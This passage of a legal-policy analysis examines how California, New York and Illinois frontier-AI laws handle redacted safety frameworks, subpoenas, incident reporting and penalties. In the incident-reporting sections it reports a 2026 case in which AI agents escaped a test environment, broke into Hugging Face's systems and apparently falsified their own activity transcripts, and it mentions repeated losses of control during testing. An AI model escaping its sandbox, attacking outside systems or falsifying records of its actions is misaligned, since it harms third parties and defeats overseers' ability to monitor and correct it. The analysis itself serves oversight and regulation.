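The March 2025 version of New York's first bill, published by the New York State Senate, had the same rule, giving the attorney general access to the unredacted protocol on request. The version that passed in June, which AGORA reproduces, extended this right to the state's homeland security division and allowed redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". A company could not have withheld a passage from these officials merely because it was a trade secret. But if it had designed a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge with a federal agency,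 some of the questions might be classified, and it could not lawfully have shown those to a state official without clearance. That would also have been true under the March version, so the change in wording probably mattered little. Neither version gave officials a right to see test records on request.

A refusal would have been riskier in New York, where the attorney general could have sought a penalty even if the refusal caused no harm. In California, a refusal would usually have led only to a court order.

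### What the enacted laws leave out

SB 53, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services a right to read the text that developers redact. New York's replacement, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also omits this right, as does the Illinois act.

| Law | Full protocol or framework | Test records | Audit report |
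|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | On request, unredacted | No right of access | On request, unredacted |
| First RAISE text, as passed | On request, with only the redactions federal law requires | No right of access | No audit |
| SB 53 | No right of access | No right of access | No audit |
| New York's replacement | No right of access | No right of access | No audit |
| Illinois act | No right of access | No right of access | On request, but redacted |

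The states do receive some documents without asking, such as incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. New York and Illinois also require a large frontier developer to name a contact person who is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from government. An official therefore knows whom to ask for a redacted passage, but neither act requires that person to provide it. (New York's new office could require more by rule.)

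All three enacted laws state that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so an attorney general can still use the ordinary tools for investigating a business, above all the investigative subpoena.

A subpoena can reach documents that the law never required the company to keep. If the company that summarized its 60-page assessment in two paragraphs still has the full assessment, an attorney general can demand it, but a subpoena can't recover it if the company has lawfully deleted it. Legislators made records slower to obtain by dropping access on request, and dropping the broad retention duty made it more likely that the records would no longer exist.

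### California's investigative subpoenas

Section 11180 of California's Government Code gives the head of a state department, including the attorney general, a general power to investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and violations of the law. According to Public.law's online copy of section 11181, the department head can inspect and copy records, issue subpoenas for documents and testimony, and send written questions.

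The attorney general can demand records without first filing a lawsuit. In the leading case, *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court compared this power to a grand jury's. Quoting an earlier federal case, the court said that an agency may investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not." In principle, then, California's attorney general could demand the unredacted text of every published framework without any evidence of wrongdoing.

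A company that objects can refuse to comply and state its reasons. Under Public.law's *Government Code section 11187*, the attorney general must then ask a superior court to enforce the subpoena, and a court can decide whether the objection is valid only in that proceeding. The judge checks whether the attorney general issued the subpoena properly and whether it meets legal and constitutional standards, but does not decide whether the company broke the law. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the court can treat disobeying its order as contempt.

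This procedure protects companies, but it also makes delay cheap, because contempt becomes possible only after a judge has ruled. A recent case shows how long that can take. The attorney general was investigating whether the plastics industry had misled Californians about recycling, and in August 2022 his office served a subpoena on a trade group, the Plastics Industry Association. It sought old newsletters and bulletins, along with papers that a Delaware library had once held. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order re* (2025) records what followed:

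- In May 2024, the attorney general asked the court to enforce the subpoena.
- In July 2024, the association moved to quash the service of the court papers. The court denied the motion in November on procedural grounds.
- In February 2025, the court enforced the subpoena in full and gave the association until 25 April to comply.

The deadline came about two years and eight months after the association received the subpoena. Most of that time passed before the attorney general went to court. The court took a little over eight months, so an attorney general who petitioned promptly might have the documents within a year if there were no appeal.

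A frontier developer would probably have a weaker case than the association did. The association argued that California had no jurisdiction over it, and the court disagreed, partly because the association employed a lobbyist in Sacramento. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not make that argument because they have their headquarters in California. A demand for redacted passages would also be short and precise, so it would be hard to call it vague or burdensome, especially when the law already requires the company to keep the unredacted text.

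Developers would probably object that the passages contain trade secrets. California's rules of evidence protect trade secrets unless doing so would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A judge can also order a company to produce a document on condition that the state keeps it confidential. The company's lawyers would have much more to dispute in a demand for every test record on a model.

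Even if the five-year retention period ends during a long dispute, the company cannot safely delete the passage once the subpoena arrives. In California, it is a crime to deliberately destroy a document to keep it out of an official investigation.

### New York's section 63(12)

New York's main tool is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, enacted in 1956. The full section, reproduced in Justia's *NY Exec L § 63* (2025), lists the attorney general's duties. Subdivision 12 applies to businesses that engage in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" (quoted in a court opinion on Counsel Stack) or in persistent fraud or illegality. The attorney general can issue subpoenas while preparing the case and can ask a court for an injunction on five days' notice.

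*Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) describes this authority as broad and lists nursing homes and debt relief companies among its recent targets. According to Kelley Drye's *What We Learned from … New York*, a lawyer in the attorney general's office said the office reads the statute to cover repeated violations of any federal, state or local law. On that reading, it also covers repeated violations of the RAISE Act.

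The statute defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so even one misleading statement on a developer's website could qualify. A company's failure to keep a single redacted passage seems less likely to meet that definition.

New York legislators have avoided this problem in other laws. The New York State Senate's *Section 17-214*, part of the election law, expressly allows the attorney general to issue subpoenas in any investigation to enforce its provisions. One article of the General Business Law, also on the Senate's site, lets the attorney general require a person to give a written account of the facts under oath. Another, reproduced in LegalFix's *863* (2019), provides that repeated violations automatically count as persistent fraud or illegality under section 63(12). The replacement RAISE Act is also in the General Business Law but contains neither kind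 of clause. The omission probably does not defeat a subpoena, but it gives a developer an extra argument against one.

In New York, a company can ask the attorney general to withdraw or narrow a subpoena and, if that fails, ask a judge to quash it without waiting to be taken to court. If the company does nothing, the attorney general can ask a judge to compel it to comply. The five days' notice applies only to the injunction. A dispute over documents can take months and continue on appeal.

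New York's courts also require slightly more than California's. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the state's highest court required the attorney general to show legal authority, relevance and some factual basis for the investigation. The burden is light because courts presume the attorney general is acting in good faith. But wanting assurance that developers are complying may not be enough, and a subpoena sent to every developer without suspicion of any would be easier to challenge in New York than in California.

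### Illinois and its puzzling audit clause

The Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general no new power to demand documents before suing. The attorney general would most likely use the state's Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act, which allows subpoenas for documents to investigate deceptive business practices. A company can object to a subpoena in court, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it.

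That fits a developer that published a false statement about its safety work. It fits less well if a developer violated its framework without misleading any customer, although publishing a promise and ignoring it may itself be deceptive. Illinois legislators often make a violation of another law a violation of the Consumer Fraud Act as well. Doing so here would have settled the question, but they did not.

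Officials have one right of access on request, which covers the yearly audit report. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also give them access to the report "with redactions, upon request". Read literally, this clause lets officials request a copy they already have.

Another part of the act exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit report held by either office from public-records requests. The legislators therefore expected the state to hold unredacted reports at least occasionally, but the act does not provide a way to get them. The exemption could still apply, because the attorney general could obtain the full report by subpoena, in a lawsuit or voluntarily from a developer.

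The most likely explanation is careless editing. The March 2025 version of New York's bill had a very similar audit section, and it gave the attorney general access to the *unredacted* report on request. Illinois's drafters may have started from similar wording and changed the access clause without changing the exemption. This is a guess, but the act has at least one similar error. Its exemption for employees' reports refers to Section 30, which has nothing to do with employees, instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower protections.

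Each year, a private auditor in Illinois will be entitled to read passages that state officials cannot see just by asking. A subpoena to the auditor might not help, because the developer can forbid auditors to take notes or keep copies. The attorney general would probably have to seek the passages from the developer.

### Constitutional limits

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches, but it gives businesses little protection against a demand for specific documents. The main authority is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the federal case that *Brovelli* drew on. The Federal Trade Commission had obtained a court decree ordering salt producers to stop certain practices, and later required them to file reports showing their compliance. The companies objected that this was a fishing expedition. The US Supreme Court upheld the requirement,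 reasoning that a demand is generally lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

The salt producers were already under an order, and the government wanted to check that they were following it. Similarly, a large frontier developer has a statutory duty to follow its own framework, and an attorney general who asked for the redacted cut-off would be checking its compliance with that duty.

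*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how the state may demand records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority did not question the duty to keep the records, and it suggested that officers use an administrative subpoena, which the owner could challenge.

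The older AI bills were more exposed to this objection than the enacted laws are. Neither bill provided for any review before a developer had to hand over its protocol, and the first RAISE text backed the demand with a large penalty. A developer could have argued that it faced the same choice as the hotel owners. But only a court could impose the penalty, so a judge would have heard the developer's objection before it paid anything. Courts might also have read a right of review into the bills. An attorney general who uses California's subpoena procedure avoids the problem, because the company can refuse and wait for a judge.

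*Patel* also bears on demands that repeat automatically. In 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data about their hosts every month, holding that the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment. A rule requiring a developer to file a few redacted pages would be much easier to defend, because the New York law covered large amounts of data about thousands of people.

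Companies can also object on First Amendment grounds. The Plastics Industry Association argued that the subpoena would discourage political activity by exposing its members and internal debates. The Sacramento court rejected this, partly because an early newsletter had told readers that it was not confidential and encouraged them to share it. That reasoning would not help the state against a developer whose passages really are secret. But it is difficult to see how disclosing a test threshold to an official, unlike disclosing a membership list, would discourage political activity.

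A claim of retaliation is a more serious threat to an attorney general's demand for records. In May 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order stopping the Texas attorney general from enforcing a demand for documents against Media Matters, which had published critical reports about the social network X. The court found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. A developer that had publicly criticized a state's AI policy could make a similar claim if it alone received a subpoena. The attorney general could best counter that claim by sending the same request to every developer, but this is harder in New York, which requires a factual basis for a request.

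Some targets try to avoid the state's own courts. The plastics association asked a federal court in Washington, D.C. to stop California's subpoena, but the judge found that the court had no jurisdiction over the California attorney general (Sullivan, 2025, *Plastics Group Loses Challenge To Calif.'s Pollution Subpoena*). California withdrew its subpoena to the American Chemistry Council, another target of the same investigation, and argued that the group's First Amendment suit was now moot, but a judge let the suit continue (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Chemical Industry Group Suit Survives Against California’s Bonta*).

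### Keeping the text secret

California's general rules limit what officials may do with redacted text once the state has it. Under *Government Code section 11183* (Public.law), an officer who reveals a company's confidential business information obtained by subpoena commits a misdemeanor and can no longer act for the department. The officer may still report to the department head, testify in court, or share the material with prosecutors and enforcement agencies, including those in other states, that agree to keep it confidential. California's attorney general could therefore give counterparts in New York or Illinois a threshold that a developer had redacted.

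Public-records laws pose a different risk because they let journalists and competitors request documents the state holds. SB 1047 exempted any protocol or audit report that a developer gave to the attorney general. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports, but does not mention redacted passages. New York's replacement exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and any report that its new office passes to another government body, but it also does not mention subpoenaed text.

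These gaps are probably small. California's Public Records Act already protects the attorney general's investigation files. New York's freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety, which should cover most of what a developer would redact. The first RAISE text contained no exemptions of its own, so only general ones like these would have applied.

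Theft may be a bigger worry, because a state office that collected unredacted frameworks and weapons tests from several developers would attract hackers. California and Illinois let only staff with a "specific need to know" see reports on internal use, but that rule does not cover subpoenaed passages. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive pages at the company's offices instead of taking copies, since Section 11181 allows them to inspect records as well as copy them.

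States may also want a safe way to share the records they hold. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes exchanging confidential frontier AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If the platform worked for those reports, it could presumably carry redacted passages too.

Records are hardest to keep secret if the attorney general sues, because California's subpoena law allows the state to present in court what it has found. The company can ask the judge to seal the evidence, but California courts do so only when an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see it. A judge would probably seal questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but might not seal a score that would only embarrass the company.

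## What prompts a request for the records

An attorney general who can obtain a company's unredacted documents still needs a reason to request them, and until then the redacted passages may have no effect. Officials are most likely to learn of a possible violation from a developer's incident report, its summary of the risks of its internal models, an employee, or a visible contradiction between its framework and a model's release.

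### Reports of critical safety incidents

All three laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it identically, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
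- A catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, comes true.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use of a model.

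The date in the report helps an investigator work out which version of the company's framework applied then and ask for the redacted parts. But the report does not have to name the test, safeguard or passage of the framework that failed, so an official would have to guess which other records matter. The office also has no power under SB 53 to demand a follow-up report.

The agency that receives the report may share it with the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive these reports directly, so a request for records could follow sooner.

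### Whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable

The definition is so narrow that it arguably excluded the best-known AI safety incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. AI agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

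Only California's law was in force. The incident was a loss of control and a cyberattack that no human had ordered, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes such attacks. But it injured nobody, and the damage was far below the definition's billion-dollar threshold. That left only the category for deception, which has several conditions.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* later described some agents as having falsified their own activity transcripts, which makes deception easier to show. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably did not apply, because this test was designed to elicit hacking.

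The hardest condition is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena regard the incident as far removed from mass casualties and point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible harm somewhat. California could reply that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without permission is good evidence that the risk is greater than anyone had assumed. A court might accept that, but a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised that no report was due.

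It is also unclear whether the unreleased model counts as a frontier model. According to LawAI, publicly available data does not show whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

Under this wording, the developer must judge whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before it has to report anything, although officials need the report to make that judgment themselves. Even a mandatory report might have added little to what OpenAI had already published. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would probably have left open, such as how long the company took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

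A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so a victim could alert the state directly, but the same narrow definition applies to those reports.

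California may widen the definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments that would cover incidents like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report specific observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since otherwise a company could avoid reporting them by not looking for them. OpenAI also publicly asked the state in August to add to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

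### The demands that followed

Officials started asking questions because the incident was in the news. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation. At the end of the month, his office served the company with an investigative subpoena and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

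In its November complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says the company answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

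According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Most of those incidents were presumably less serious, and few if any would have met SB 53's definition. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the state might never have asked about the other incidents. One visible incident can lead officials to many hidden ones, but only if the company still has records of them and hands them over.

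Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November, about seven weeks after the subpoena. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint's first page cites the statutes behind those claims but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct that breaks other laws. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. This resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, although an internal policy may not be part of that framework.

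In November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups also used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing a series of incidents in which AI models had acted without human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They could not have sued directly over SB 53's publication and reporting duties. If their case goes forward, they may be able to demand documents from all five companies.

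None of these demands appears to have been for the text a company redacted from its framework, so nobody outside government has yet seen how an official would use the narrow duty.

### Reports from employees

An employee can give an attorney general the most precise lead. Suppose the company that blacked out its cut-off releases a model that scored above it. If the model harms nobody, there is no incident to report, and the public cannot see the contradiction because it does not know the cut-off and may not know the score. An employee who ran the test knows both, and could tell the attorney general which passage to ask for, which test to compare it with, and who approved the release.

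SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's publication and reporting rules. The term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the person who ran the weapons test but not an engineer on another team who heard about it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

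The title overstates the problem somewhat, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a state law. The engineer on the other team would therefore have some protection for reporting that the company had broken its framework, but an engineer who reported a danger that broke no rule would have less.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This may solve some problems early, but the state doesn't learn of concerns that stay inside the company. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no retention period for these complaints.

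It is too early to know how often employees come forward. The attorney general's first yearly summary of their reports, which will be anonymous and aggregated, is due in 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a similar summary of critical safety incidents that year.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI with a model that the public could not use, so these summaries cover the kind of risk involved.

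Assessment summaries arrive before anything has gone wrong, and each one refers to a particular assessment. An official who reads that a company found its newest model hard to monitor knows that a longer document must have existed, and can request that document specifically.

LawAI points out that a developer has to summarize only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. A company that assesses thoroughly and finds something alarming gives the state more cause for concern than one that barely looked. The narrow duty does not cover these assessments either.

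The summary also may not reach anyone who could act on it. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports and employees' reports to other state agencies, but LawAI finds no equivalent permission for the internal-use summaries. An emergency planner who spotted a breach of a company's framework might have to hope that the attorney general asked about it independently.

### Contradictions that outsiders can see

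The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the required safeguards.

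OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the safety report published with the model had clarified it. OpenAI argued that there was no violation because its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

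Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on SB 1047, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation and has apparently announced nothing about the allegation since.

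The dispute is about what the framework meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. The relevant sentences of the framework were public, so to settle the first question an investigator would want the drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote them. The second depends on the full results of the substitute tests and on what the internal experts concluded. The narrow duty doesn't help answer either question. The broad duty would probably have preserved the test results, if OpenAI had relied on them in an assessment that the law required, but not the drafts or the experts' reasoning.

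Outsiders could spot this apparent contradiction only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the model's risk category. If the company had redacted the rule, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the release. Redaction therefore tends to prevent outsiders from finding contradictions that would prompt a request for the redacted passages, which companies must keep.

The table compares the triggers under California's law.

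| Trigger | What the official learns | Does it point to a particular record? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The date and a short description | Partly, since the date identifies the version of the framework | Usually requires injury or enormous damage |
| Employee's report | Whatever the employee knows | Often yes | Depends on one person taking a risk |
| Internal-use summary | The outline of an assessment | Yes, the full assessment | The developer need not keep the assessment |
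| Visible contradiction | A published rule and a release that seems to break it | Sometimes, such as the tests the company relied on | Does not work for a redacted rule |

### A deterrence sum

Even a record that nobody reads might discourage violations, if a company fears that somebody will read it one day. A simple sum shows how strong that effect could be:

expected penalty = chance of attention × chance the records prove the case × penalty

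The probabilities in this example are invented, but $1 million is the most a court can impose for one violation of SB 53. Suppose an attorney general has a 5% chance of learning of a violation. Without retained records, the attorney general could prove the case 20% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.20 × $1 million, or $10,000. If a retention duty raises the chance of proof to 80%, the expected penalty rises to $40,000.

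If someone also read a sample of companies' records each year and caught 15% of violations, a violation would escape attention only if both this review and the ordinary triggers missed it. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. The chance of attention would therefore be about 19%, and the expected penalty about $154,000.

| Rule | Chance of attention | Chance of proof | Expected penalty |
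|---|---|---|---|
| No retention, no review | 5% | 20% | $10,000 |
| Retention only | 5% | 80% | $40,000 |
| Review only | 19.25% | 20% | $38,500 |
| Retention and review | 19.25% | 80% | $154,000 |

Retention and review each roughly quadruple the expected penalty, and together they raise it about fifteenfold because the formula multiplies their effects. The third row probably overstates the expected penalty, since a reviewer with few records to read would catch fewer than 15% of violations. This strengthens the case for combining retention and review.

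The result depends heavily on whether the company kept the right record. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the redacted passages would have proved little. If the narrow duty raised the chance of proof only from 20% to 25%, retention alone would raise the expected penalty from $10,000 to $12,500.

The chance of attention also varies between violations. A company whose AI agents break into another business will probably hear from the victim, but one that skips a biological weapons test may never be noticed unless an employee speaks up or the model eventually helps someone build a weapon. The 5% figure could be much too low for the first company and much too high for the second, whose violation might matter more.

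The maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter a developer that could earn an extra $3 million by releasing a model a few weeks before its safeguards were ready, even if punishment were certain. It is less than one day's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

So if kept records do deter large developers, it is probably for reasons other than the size of the penalty. Business customers and investors might react badly to proof that a company had ignored its own limit on weapons knowledge, and its rivals would publicize that proof. The same records could also serve as evidence under other laws with larger consequences. In the OpenAI lawsuit, California wants the company to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue, which could cost far more than $1 million.

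Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think an inquiry is. Before July 2026, an executive might reasonably have thought that no attorney general would ever ask about an internal test. After the subpoena and the lawsuit, executives at other companies probably think such an inquiry is much more likely.

Record keeping can also change how staff behave, even if no official ever asks for the records. Someone who must write down why a model passed a test, and knows that colleagues or a court may read it, has a reason to do the test properly. An employee may also be more willing to report a violation if a document can confirm it, which would make violations more likely to be noticed as well as proven. Honest companies benefit too. If OpenAI's tests clearly showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, the company could have answered the Midas Project better with the full records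 than it did through a spokesperson.

Staff who expect a hostile reader may instead write less, discuss bad results by phone, or pass everything through the company's lawyers. They may even avoid tests whose results they would rather not have on file. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if reporting duties depend on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a company has a reason to skip them. The narrow duty should cause less of this than the broad duty would have, because it covers so little of what staff write, but for the same reason it probably does less to make them careful.

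## How kept records become proof of a violation

An attorney general who obtains a developer's records can use them only to prove conduct the law punishes. The laws in all three states punish only a few kinds of conduct, and losing the records is not one of them.

### What the laws punish

The California Legislature set penalties for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a required "compliant document", makes a banned misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The New York State Senate copied the list, and the Illinois General Assembly added a penalty for failing to have the yearly audit.

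| Conduct by a large frontier developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Making a banned false or misleading statement | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Breaking its own framework | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
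| Failing to have the yearly audit | No audit duty | No audit duty | Penalty |
| Failing to keep redacted text for five years | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Within these caps, the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The $1,000-a-day fines for failing to register in New York and Illinois do not cover redacted text either. The first RAISE text included a penalty for failing to keep records, but New York's legislators dropped it with the rest of that text.

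Also, only large frontier developers can owe a penalty, although every frontier developer must keep any text it redacts, report incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $400 million in revenue could delete its redacted text the day after publication and owe no penalty under any of the three laws.

The penalty for unreported incidents also has a gap. Politico concluded that SB 53's rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If that is right, OpenAI could have kept quiet about the incident without risking an SB 53 penalty. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener has called the gap a mistake.

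### Other ways to punish a lost record

A state could argue that a document is not "compliant" if the developer failed to keep the text it removed. That argument is stronger when the redactions were unnecessary, because they make a framework defective on the day the developer publishes it. If the developer redacts properly and deletes the removed text two years later, the published document is as compliant as before.

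A better route is the developer's own framework, which must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. If a company writes there that it keeps a full copy of every version, deleting one violates the framework, and the penalty can reach $1 million. This exposes the more careful company to a risk that a company making no such promise avoids.

California could also use its Unfair Competition Law, which covers breaches of other laws by businesses of any size, including the smaller developers. A company would argue that legislators deliberately left record keeping out of the conduct they chose to punish. Courts usually allow these claims unless the other statute forbids them, so the state would probably win that argument.

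A suit under California's Unfair Competition Law over deleted records might not win much money, because the law allows up to $2,500 per violation and one deleted passage could easily count as one violation. If the passage would have proved that the company broke its framework, the company would risk $2,500 by deleting it, compared with $1 million by keeping it. A court could also order the company to keep its records in future, which would expose it to contempt if it deleted more.

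New York's section 63(12) probably does not cover the loss of a single passage. Illinois may be where a loss is most likely to be discovered. From 2028, auditors there must check compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the retention duty and describe any material deviation in a report that the developer publishes in redacted form. The developer would owe no penalty for the deviation itself, but its customers and the attorney general could read about it.

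### Proving that a company skipped a test

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework on 3 January 2028 that includes the sentence "Before every release, we run [redacted] on the final version of the model." The redacted words are "a 500-question test of biological weapons knowledge, with search tools". On 1 March the company releases a model and states in its transparency report that it completed every assessment its framework requires.

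In June 2029, an employee tells the attorneys general of all three states that the company skipped the test to meet its launch date. The company replies that it did test the model. Its records show that staff gave the final version only 50 questions, without search tools, and that the box for the full test on the release checklist is blank. In a message from late February, a manager wrote that the full test could wait until after launch.

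In the public sentence, the company promised only some test before release, and it ran one. Only the removed words, which the company kept, show that this short test was not the one it had promised. If staff had run no test, the state could have proved the breach from the public sentence and the checklist. The narrow duty therefore helps most when a company replaces a demanding test with an easier one.

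The state would have to prove its account is more likely true than not, the usual standard in civil cases. It would need to prove several separate facts, and the narrow duty covers only one of them.

| What the state must prove | Best evidence | Do the three laws make the company keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company had more than $500 million in revenue in 2027 | Financial accounts | No, though tax and securities laws may |
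| Training the model took more than 10^26 operations | Computing logs | No |
| The framework promised the full test | The redacted passage | Yes, for five years |
| The company did not run it | Checklist, messages, test logs, testimony | No |
| The company stated that it had | The published transparency report | No, but the public can save a copy |

The fourth row is usually the hardest to prove, because the state has to show that something did not happen. A missing test log is not enough, since the company may have run the test and lost the log. The manager's message is much better evidence, and courts generally admit a company's own documents against it. But the three laws would not have stopped the company from deleting its messages every 90 days. Under the broad duty, a missing write-up would itself have been a violation.

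The maximum penalty depends on how courts count violations. A state could allege three: breaking the framework, misleading the public, and publishing a noncompliant transparency report, because its summary of the tests was wrong. Three violations would allow a penalty of $3 million in California. In New York and Illinois, if the court treated two of the three as later violations, the maximum would be $7 million in each state, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two. The total across the three states would be $17 million, or $3 million if each court found only one violation.

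### The good-faith exception

In all three states, the ban on misleading statements does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The company would probably have to prove both good faith and reasonableness, because courts usually place that burden on the party relying on an exception.

Suppose the employee who wrote the transparency report asked the testing team whether it had finished every assessment, and a team leader wrote back "yes". If the writer reasonably believed the answer, the claim over the misleading statement might fail. A writer who never asked may still have been honest, but the statement is harder to call reasonable, because a glance at the checklist would have shown the blank box.

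The laws do not specify whether a court should judge good faith by what the writer alone knew or by what the company as a whole knew. The manager knew that the company had postponed the test, but the writer did not. If only the writer's knowledge counts, a company could protect itself by keeping the people who write its reports away from the people who run its tests. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, since the ban applies to the developer and not to its individual staff.

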